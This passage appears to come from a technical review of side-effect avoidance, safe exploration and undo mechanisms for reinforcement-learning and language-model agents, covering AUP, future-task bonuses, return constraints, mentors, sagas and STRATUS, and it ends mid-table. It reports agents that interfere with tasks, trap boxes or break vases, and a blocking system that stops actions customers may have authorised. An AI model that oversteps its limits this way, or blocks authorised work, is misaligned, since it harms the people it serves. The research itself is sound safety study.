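*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of possible states, so an agent could not learn a goal that gives every state its own random reward. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, and it was constructed without reference to the green patterns. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on the task with the penalty included. The paper compared AUP with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common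 training algorithm, used without a penalty.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Create cells on a quiet board | 28% | Higher |
| append-still | The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Create cells on a board where new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

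AUP did worst at limiting side effects on prune-still-easy, where it removed only a quarter of them. An agent with a much simpler penalty, on the number of cells that differ from the start, did far better there but earned less reward. It also caused fewer side effects than AUP on append-still. On that task, AUP earned less than the agent with no penalty, and its episodes averaged about 780 steps instead of 472. These boards change only because of what the agent does, so counting changed cells comes close to the hidden score. On append-spawn, where the board changes by itself, the agent with the simpler penalty usually earned nothing.

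AUP restricts the agent less because it tolerates changes that are easy to undo. If the agent can move between two states in at most k steps in either direction, with certainty, and an auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1, the best attainable value under that reward differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97 and k = 2, the limit is 1.97, while the largest possible difference between any two states is about 33. An AUP agent can therefore push a crate aside for a small penalty, whereas the simpler penalty treats a moved crate like any other change.

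The 28 per cent figure for append-still-easy is probably somewhat favourable to AUP. In a second experiment on other randomly generated boards for the same task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO while earning 98 per cent of the reward. Turner and colleagues noted that the results seem sensitive to which boards the generator produces. They scored the agents on the boards used in training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of boards. Even when every episode used a new board, one version of AUP caused clearly fewer side effects than PPO. They did not test AUP on SafeLife's navigation tasks, in which the agent must cross either a fragile pattern or one that grows back. Those tasks would have been the most direct test of whether AUP can distinguish lasting from temporary damage.

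It is also unclear why one arbitrary goal works. Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying a pattern lowers what the agent can attain under most goals, so a penalty based on any single goal is likely to reflect the loss. If that were the whole explanation, adding goals should not make the results worse, but four or eight goals worked worse than one, although more goals had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. Poor estimates may partly explain this, because the penalty uses learned Q-values and the paper found that some auxiliary rewards are much harder to learn than others. AUP agents also learned append-still-easy faster than PPO did, and the penalty may have unintentionally guided them towards the task.

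### A reward for staying able to do the next task

Krakovna and colleagues arrived at a similar measure in 2020 from a different starting point. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore treated the current task as the first of two, with the second unknown and starting wherever the first one ends. The agent receives a bonus for the expected reward on that future task:

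bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task, which the paper set equal for all states. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s, discounted by γ. The weight β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before then, where 1 − γ is treated as the chance that the task ends at any given step.

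This bonus gives the agent a strong reason to interfere. Take a world with two states, where the default action moves the agent from the first to the second and there is no way back. By staying in the first state, the agent keeps both within reach, at the cost of a short delay if the future task turns out to be the second. Krakovna and colleagues showed that staying is better whenever

F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second).

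With γ = 0.99, the agent stays put unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely to be the future goal. An agent in the sushi restaurant would take the dish for the same reason.

They removed this incentive by adding an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. Both agents then pursue the same future task, and the real agent earns the bonus only when both have reached the goal. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Reaching the goal before the reference agent doesn't increase the bonus either. With γ = 0.9, a real agent two steps from the goal earns 0.9⁴, or 0.66, instead of 0.81 if the reference agent is four steps away.

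In a deterministic environment, the bonus for a task is min(γⁿ, γᵐ), where n is the number of steps the real agent needs and m the number the reference agent needs. No policy can get a larger bonus than the default policy, so there is no incentive to interfere. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline would impose a penalty of max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0), which equals γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ). The agent can't affect γᵐ, so the bonus and the penalty create the same incentives. The future-task method therefore mainly adds a reason for counting lost states and a proof about interference, rather than new behaviour. The proof does not cover environments with chance events.

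The paper tested the method on the sushi restaurant, a vase on the shortest path, the box test and a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In Sokoban, the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls to reach the coins sooner. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward whether or not it trapped boxes, and it trapped every box. The future-task agent with a reference agent avoided side effects and interference in every grid where exact calculation was possible. Without the reference agent, it interfered with the sushi in every episode.

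Exact calculation ran out of memory on a Sokoban grid with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values still trapped about one box per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. On the sushi test, the reference agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

### How narrow the useful range of λ can be

AUP and the future-task method both require the designer to choose a weight. In the gridworld tests of AUP, the agent pushes the crate into the corner when the weight, λ, is very small. When λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal. Reaching it would end the episode and leave the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty would equal Scale and the net reward would be 1 − λ, which is negative.

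Turner and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one can "seemingly" start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves effectively. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the advice without that qualification. Armstrong and Levinstein had thought this procedure unsafe because one step may skip the useful range of λ. Lindner and colleagues added that other common tuning procedures have the same weakness.

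The delivery robot shows when this happens. With the earlier numbers, the detour is the best choice for any λ between 0.36 and about 37, where its penalty would cancel its reward. A designer who starts at 100 and keeps halving λ will land in that range. If the auxiliary goals depended more on where the robot is standing, as they do with a low discount factor, the detour might change the Q-values by 6.3 in total instead of 0.3. Its scaled penalty would then be 0.45, and it would be best only for λ between about 1.65 and 1.78. A designer who started at 8 and kept halving λ would see the robot stand still at 8, 4 and 2, then break the vase at 1. At a total change of 6.4, the detour would have 80 per cent of the short route's reward and 80 per cent of its penalty, so no value of λ would make the robot prefer it to both the short route and doing nothing.

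In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight at which the agent still completes its task. This rule cannot show whether any weight lets the agent complete the task without the side effect. For the robot in the last example, it would select a λ at which the robot delivers the box and breaks the vase.

In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. These values are not comparable with those for the gridworlds, because the SafeLife version averages the penalty over the auxiliary goals and leaves out Scale. Turner and colleagues increased λ gradually during training, from 0.001, because an agent that faces a large penalty before it has learned the task may settle on doing nothing. The more cautious procedure is the reverse, starting with a high λ. While λ is small, the agent has little reason to avoid damage,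 which is acceptable in a simulated game but could be harmful if a robot were learning in a real room.

A designer could instead set a limit on total impact and let the training algorithm find the λ that enforces it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically linked, since λ acts as the penalty for exceeding such a limit. A limit may be easier to discuss than a value of λ, but the designer would still have to know how much change in the auxiliary Q-values corresponds to a broken vase.

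## Restricting exploration to actions the agent can recover from

An impact penalty works only if the agent can predict which actions will incur it. The agents in the AUP tests had a perfect model or a simulated world to practise in, but a robot learning by trial in a real room may have neither. It can't estimate the penalty for a disaster it has never seen, and the first one may destroy it.

The alternative to a penalty is a constraint that lets the agent explore only where it expects to be able to get back. This requires less knowledge than a penalty does. A rover at the top of a slope needs to know only that it may not be able to climb back up, not what lies at the bottom or how bad it would be to get stuck there. It can learn to judge slopes close to home, on ground gentle enough to climb again, and go further as its skill improves. A constraint also prevents an overestimate of the reward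 in some unexplored place from outweighing the penalty and leading the agent over a cliff.

### Why learning guarantees assume that every mistake can be undone

Theorists often judge a learning agent by its regret, the difference between the total reward the best policy would have earned from the start and what the agent earned. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This is achievable in an ergodic environment because the agent can recover from any mistake and loses only the reward it misses while recovering.

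Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors and gets a reward of 0.5 per step for staying outside. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step and the other to a pit that gives none, and neither door opens from the inside. Over T steps, an agent that knew which door led to the room would get a total reward of about T. An agent that doesn't know can expect about T/2, whether it stays outside or picks a door at random, so its expected regret is about T/2 however good its algorithm is. If the pit had a ladder, the agent could try a door, climb out if necessary and lose only a few steps.

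Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that a much weaker standard also leads to disaster. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on,

where h is the agent's history so far, V^π(h) is the discounted reward it can expect from there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(h) is what the best policy could expect from the same point. The agent must achieve this with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could describe. Because the comparison starts from the present, an agent already in the pit meets the standard.

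The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it never has a recognisable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer destroy itself would also have lost much of its ordinary ability.

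The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it gave up on one after nine attempts. Some computable environment would match everything the agent had seen but give the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. The agent would never make that attempt there either, so it would fall permanently short of the best policy, contradicting the guarantee. If each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts.

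A similar theorem covers agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. Neither theorem specifies when the disaster will happen, and both assume that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent can avoid the conclusion by giving up the guarantee that it will approach the optimum. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, one that weighs possible outcomes by their probabilities, choosing between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while the other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 per step from then on. The agent starts with an even chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try is worthwhile. If a try at step 100 still gives nothing, the probability that it never will is 102/103 and a further try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops. It may miss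 a large reward, but it no longer has to try every dangerous action to learn what happens.

### A required chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel defined the return constraint in 2012 by imagining that somebody might recall the agent at any moment. An outward policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

Pr(the agent gets home from S_T by following π_r) ≥ δ,

where S_T is the agent's state at the random recall time T. The probability covers the journey, the recall time and the agent's uncertainty about the environment itself. The agent then chooses the δ-safe policy that explores best.

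They rejected three simpler definitions of safety. A list of safe states fails because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state, and therefore on its whole policy. Requiring only that some way home exists is too weak, because the agent may not know which of two paths leads home. The third definition replaces the agent's uncertainty with average transition probabilities, which can overstate its chance of getting home. For example, a door on the way home may be either always locked or always unlocked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a 0.5 chance of opening the door, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually. Its actual chance of getting through is 0.5, however often it pushes.

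Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by turning 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, into a journey home where each step works only if a particular variable is true.

They therefore substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check. It uses the average transition probabilities but subtracts a correction wherever the agent is unsure. If a move either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is p, the correction is 2p(1 − p). At the door, the correction is 0.5 per push, which lowers the estimated chance of getting home from 1 to 0. The true chance is 0.5. Because the corrected estimate is never too high, any policy that meets the condition is δ-safe, but the agent will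 also reject some safe policies.

The agent first finds the best return policy and a lower bound on its chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the outward policy that explores best while keeping the expected value of that bound at δ or more. It repeats both steps after every move, because each observation may reveal a new way back or rule out an old one.

The main test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares, with terrain heights from orbital images. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into a crater and not get out. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain.

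| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average probabilities without the correction did just as badly, even with δ set to 0.98. At δ = 1, the rover could not explore safely at all. The results suggest that a constraint can help exploration as well as safety, but the rover explored most at a setting that allowed up to a 30 per cent chance of no return. The algorithm replans after each move and applies δ to each plan separately, so δ is not the rover's chance of surviving the whole mission.

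*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation, for environments without chance events. Its agent starts with a set of points known to be safe and expands it, visiting a new point only after establishing that the point meets the safety condition.

How much this protects other things depends on how home is defined. If home is just the delivery robot's starting square, the robot can break the vase and still drive back. Breaking the vase prevents a return only if the definition also requires the vase to be intact. Under either definition, the test is whether the agent can return to a single state, whereas relative reachability counts all the states the agent can no longer reach.

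### What a limit on average cost allows

The second step of the rover's calculation is a constrained MDP, an MDP with a cost as well as a reward. The agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and d is the limit. For the rover, the cost is 1 if it can't get home when recalled and 0 if it can, so the limit is 1 − δ. This makes the expected cost a probability of disaster, which is what a designer would want to control.

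With other costs, the limit guarantees much less. Suppose breaking a vase costs 1, burning down the house costs 1,000, and the limit is an average of 1 per run. Ignoring discounting, the robot may break one vase on every run, or leave the vases alone and burn the house down on one run in a thousand. Both policies have an average cost of 1, but over a thousand runs the second has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one fire. Discounting weakens the limit further, because with γ = 0.99 a fire at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent of its cost.

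A designer can respond by constraining the worst outcomes separately, or by limiting the variance of the reward as well as its average. But these limits apply to the policy the agent follows, and an agent that is still learning doesn't yet know which policies comply. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that earlier theoretical results needed strong assumptions to get round this without outside help: the agent knows from the start a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, it returns periodically to its starting point, and it observes how much its actions count against the safety limit. None of these assumptions is safe for a robot in a stranger's house.

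### Learning the way back

The rover's method needs a model of the terrain and a state space small enough for exact planning. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent learn how to return. It trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to bring the agent back to its starting conditions. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high when the agent's state resembles the start. A walking robot, for example, gets a high reset reward when it stands upright near where it began.

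Before the forward policy acts, the agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for the proposed action. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this Q-value is the estimated probability of getting back. When the Q-value falls below a threshold Q_min, the agent drops the proposed action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, and the aborts occur further from the start. If the reset policy fails to get back on N attempts in a row, the agent asks for a hard reset, in which a person restores the starting conditions.

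In a small grid, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. Eysenbach and colleagues then compared the method with ordinary training, which uses a hard reset after every attempt. On a task where a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the agent eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned a higher reward, because it spent less time lying at the bottom of the cliff. On the puck task, allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. All the experiments were simulations, and the reported medians exclude training runs that failed to solve the task, though most experiments had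 none.

The early abort can also prevent a side effect. In another grid, the agent could finish at either of two goals for the same reward, but it could return from only one of them. The forward policy didn't favour either goal, but the reset policy kept the agent away from the one it couldn't return from. The method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes, so it doesn't suit a task such as breaking eggs, which can't be undone.

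A more serious difficulty is that the reset policy's Q-values also come from experience, while the argument for keeping the agent where it can return is that it can't judge how bad a disaster would be before seeing one. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. To limit overconfidence in unfamiliar places, they trained 20 separate estimates of the Q-value and aborted if any of them fell below the threshold. This reduces accidents, but the agent still learns from having some. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block off the table or smashed a wine glass. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states, but it still calls for help only after the block has fallen.

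### Judging reversibility from the order of events

The agent in *There Is No Turning Back* judges whether each action is reversible with a classifier trained to put events in order, so it needs no second policy. For an action that takes the agent from state s to state s′, the estimated reversibility φ̄ is the probability that s comes after s′ when both appear in a record of the agent's behaviour. If the agent goes back and forth between the two states, each comes later about half the time, so φ̄ is about 0.5. If the action breaks a vase, φ̄ is 0, because the intact vase never comes after the broken one.

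The paper proves that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2,

where φ is the true probability that the agent, following its present policy, will return to s. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the chance of return is at most 10 per cent. The guarantee runs in one direction only, since a high estimate does not prove that an action is reversible.

The paper extends the result from the agent's present policy to the best possible return policy, provided the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ. The estimate is then at least ρᴷ/2 times the best achievable chance of returning within K steps. An agent with four actions that picks at random on a tenth of its moves has ρ = 0.025. Its estimate would have to be below about five in a billion to prove that no policy could be sure of returning within five steps. In Sokoban, where undoing a push against a wall can take 17 moves, the classifier's estimates closely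 matched the truth, but the bound doesn't explain this experimental result.

The paper used the estimate both as a penalty and as a constraint. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty for actions that seem hard to undo, so the agent still takes them if the reward is high enough. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects any action that scores below a threshold and draws again until one passes. With RAE, a standard learning agent learned to solve all 1,000 Sokoban levels in the test because it spent less of its training stuck. RAC was tested on balancing a pole on a moving cart, in episodes of up to 50,000 steps. An agent that proposed random moves, with RAC filtering them, kept the pole up almost indefinitely, while two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The classifier had learned from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average.

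In the test that most resembles a side-effect problem, an agent crosses a lawn that turns brown wherever it steps. With RAC, it learned to reach its goal by the stone path without ever stepping on the grass during training, although it learned more slowly. This excludes the earlier stage, when the classifier learned from the recorded movements of a random agent. That agent must have walked on the grass for the classifier to learn that the damage was permanent. A designer could gather such records in a simulator or on an expendable lawn. *Learning to Undo* notes that the classifier compares events only within a fixed span of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer, and that RAC's single threshold needs retuning for each environment.

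A person can also write down in advance which actions are reversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools, for example to book a flight. Each tool that changes something gets a score from 0 for an irreversible action to 1 for a fully reversible one, with values in between for actions that can be reversed at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and the system blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.80.

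Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for such agents, with 150 attempted runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Blocking improved the average task reward in 8 of them. On airline tasks it helped four of the six models, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that had done best on airline tasks without blocking fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks, and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Customers may have asked for some of the blocked actions, because the reversibility score doesn't account for whether anyone authorised an action. The benchmark's reward doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented, so the results show the drawbacks of blocking more clearly than its benefits.

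### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid accidents of its own if someone else already knows which actions are safe. Cohen and colleagues followed their negative result with an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step it either does what currently seems best or lets a mentor choose the action, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers goes to 0. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

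Mentee was tested on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Mentee's exploration is provably as safe as the mentor's behaviour, but it can still cause a disaster when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly believes an unfamiliar action is good.

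Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with that case. Their agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability, and takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of the total. It then chooses the policy π that does best in the worst of those models:

max_π min_ν V_ν^π,

where ν runs over the chosen models and V_ν^π is the value of policy π if ν is true. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor might do sufficiently better than this worst case, or when every available policy has a worst-case value of 0.

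The guarantee requires that the true world is among the models, that the agent's list of possible mentors includes the real one, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. Now take any event E that has never happened, such as a fire. For every model on the list, the list must also contain a copy in which all reward stops forever once E occurs. As long as there has been no fire, no evidence can separate the true world from its copy. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, so causing a fire has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent does something else or defers. Nobody has to define a fire or tell the agent that it is bad. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

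1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the copy of the true world.

This is a strong result, but w may be tiny. If w is one in a million, 99 per cent assurance requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the choices for a period before the agent starts to act alone can raise w. The bound applies to one event at a time, and for a given β it gives less protection against events whose copies the agent considers less probable. It doesn't cover disasters the mentor causes. As with Mentee, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but there is no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter say that the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models.

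Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, returned to regret, the standard that the two doors make impossible to meet. They proved that, with a mentor and under standard assumptions from the theory of online learning, an agent can achieve

R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0,

where R(T) is its regret after T steps and Q(T) is the number of times it has asked for help. The result covers environments with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states.

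The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns between similar states. At the two doors, it could ask the mentor which one to open. But if every later pair of doors were unlike any it had seen, it would have to ask every time, and Q(T) would grow in proportion to T. If the doors are similar, the agent can apply one answer to many of them. If the number of questions grew as √T, for example, the agent would ask on 1 per cent of the first 10,000 steps and 0.1 per cent of the first million.

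A sublinear regret bound restricts single disasters more tightly than a limit on average cost does. An agent that falls into a pit halfway through a run of T steps loses reward on every remaining step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Average regret can stay near zero only if the chance of such a fall shrinks as T grows. Plaut and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

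### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

All these methods need some knowledge of what is dangerous, either from the start or from someone who has it. One could object that they work only if the designer has already solved the hard problem of identifying the dangers.

| Method | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A probabilistic model of the environment |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | A measure of closeness to the start, and some accidents that people repair |
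| *There Is No Turning Back*, with RAC | Records that include irreversible events |
| Kang and colleagues | A hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed |
| Cohen and Hutter | A trustworthy mentor, and a set of models that includes the truth |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor, and a way to tell which states are similar |

The objection is correct, and the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents implies that no better algorithm will remove it. An agent that can't rule out any environment and must eventually do as well as possible has to try everything, including whatever destroys it. Cohen and colleagues compare the remedy to raising a child. Parents keep the surroundings safe enough that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

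The amount of knowledge a method needs matters in practice, and it can be far less than a list of disasters. A height map and a limit on slopes kept the rover out of craters that nobody had marked. A mentor's behaviour may also contain knowledge that the mentor couldn't put into words. Cohen and Hutter prefer a mentor who chooses actions to one who watches and intervenes, because a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves.

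The methods also differ in what they protect if the reward omits something. Suppose the mentor would never break a vase, but the reward doesn't depend on whether vases break. The regret bound of Plaut and colleagues doesn't protect the vase, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. Under Cohen and Hutter's theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the vase alone, because no vase had been broken before. The agent would be just as reluctant to do anything useful that had never happened before.

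## Making an agent's actions undoable from outside

The methods described so far change either the agent's objective or where it may explore. Engineers can instead build safeguards into the software the agent uses. Language-model agents act through tool calls, so engineers can control what happens at each call. They can save the old state before a change, supply an operation that reverses the change, and require a person's approval for any action that can't be undone in these ways.

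There is a strong case for relying only on external undo for agents that act through software. An impact penalty depends on the agent's own estimate of its impact, but a saved copy works even if that estimate is wrong. It also requires no penalty weight or retraining. A reliable undo would make exploration safer too, because the agent could recover from a bad choice.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design of this kind for repairing online services. Language-model agents propose repairs, which must be combinations of seven predefined types of action. A separate program checks the scope, effects and conflicts of each proposal before anything runs. If it rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the agent may try up to three times. According to the paper, the architecture "does not require trusting the agent", which only chooses among actions that are already safe. The design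 still depends on someone knowing which actions are safe.

### Restoration and compensation

People use "undo" to mean either restoration or compensation. Restoration puts the earlier state back exactly, as when a program reloads the previous version of a file. Compensation is a further action that leaves things in an acceptable state, but not the earlier one.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explained the difference between rolling back a transaction and compensating for it with the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then, the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Restoring the database to its state before the sale would mean undoing every later transaction that depended on the sale, directly or indirectly. The shop instead gives a refund or store credit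 and decides separately whether to cancel the supplier's order. Korth and colleagues compared the result with a hypothetical history that contains the later transactions but not the sale. This resembles the inaction baseline, except that they did not require the two outcomes to match.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or program responsible for the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

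A backup meets only the first requirement. If an agent emails a confidential document to a stranger, restoring the mailbox deletes the sender's copy, but the stranger still knows what they read. If it pays the wrong supplier, restoring the company's accounting records makes them show money that the supplier now has. Getting the money back takes a refund, which depends on other people and may come late or with a fee deducted.

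### Undoing a task with several steps

Compensation for longer tasks comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Either all of them succeed, or the database runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied this to groups of language-model agents. Booking a trip might go as follows:

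1. One agent books a train, and the system records how to cancel it.
2. Another agent books a hotel, and the system records how to cancel that.
3. A third agent tries to book a flight, but the booking fails.
4. The system cancels the hotel and then the train, in the reverse order of booking.

The system also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out what a failure affects. If the hotel keeps a cancellation fee, the traveller does not end up exactly where they started. Other people can also see the half-finished trip while it exists, and the hotel may have turned away another guest.

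A compensating step helps only if somebody knows whether the original step took effect. If a connection drops just after an agent submits a payment, the payment may or may not have gone through, and either a refund or a second attempt could be a mistake. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents' ability to recover from such faults separately from their ability to do the task. It has 36 workflows and 36 faults, which occur at different points before or after the outside system changes.

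Where software can record its own state, an agent can restore it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services and undo any repair that makes matters worse. Before a repair of at most 20 commands, the system records the current state. After the last command, it calculates a severity score,

μ = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service guarantees + w₃ · lost capacity,

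where the weights w are positive and a complete crash counts as infinite. If μ is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise, an undo agent goes back through a list of the recorded changes and reverses them, starting with the latest.

In one of the paper's examples, a service starts at severity 15. The repair agent shuts the service down, installs a faulty version and starts it again, which raises the severity to 24 and then 30. The system undoes all three steps, returning the severity to 15. With a working version, the severity rises to 22 during the shutdown and ends at 11, so the system keeps the repair. An impact penalty applied at each step might have discouraged the shutdown that this repair required.

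Chen and colleagues proved that the severity between repairs never exceeds its initial value, because each repair either ends no worse than it began or is fully undone. The proof assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To satisfy the first assumption, the system refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two benchmarks, the agents repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier systems.

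The guarantee covers only what μ measures. A repair that corrupted customers' records without setting off an alert would not be undone, so the designer again has to think of everything that matters, this time when defining the severity score. The proof also doesn't cover severity during a repair, so customers in the example would still have lived through the period when severity was 30. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves an application's internal state or interactions with outside parties.

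The ability to undo actions may also matter less than keeping systems apart. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that configure computer networks through interfaces at several levels of abstraction, the highest of which offered transactions. Agents with the higher-level interface completed tasks more reliably but caused collateral damage at the same rate. The agents tended to abandon a task rather than disrupt neighbouring customers, and the network kept customers separate whichever interface the agent used. The pilot had only 4 to 20 runs per setting, and the interfaces differed in more than transactions. Evidence from real use is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, found that evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions came mainly from code repositories and test installations.

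### Classes of action

Before an agent acts, the software around it has to decide whether to save a copy, prepare a compensating step or call a person. Several research groups have proposed classes of action to guide this decision.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, in their sense, are those that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions, such as making a booking with a cancellation fee, can be put right at a cost. Irreversible actions include settled payments and deleting unique data.

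If an action already taken conflicts with the new request, its class limits how easily or fully the agent can comply. A compensable action always takes some expense or effort to put right, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to meet the request in full. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner or language model can't ease these limits and that engineers have to provide better tools instead. This follows from their definitions, but it applies only after the agent has acted. A better planner could still leave the payment until last, and Zhai and colleagues do mention postponing irreversible steps.

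Their method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps all the work before that point, undoes or compensates for what came after, and then makes a new plan. They tested it on simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks in 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Discarded steps per run |
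|---|---|---|
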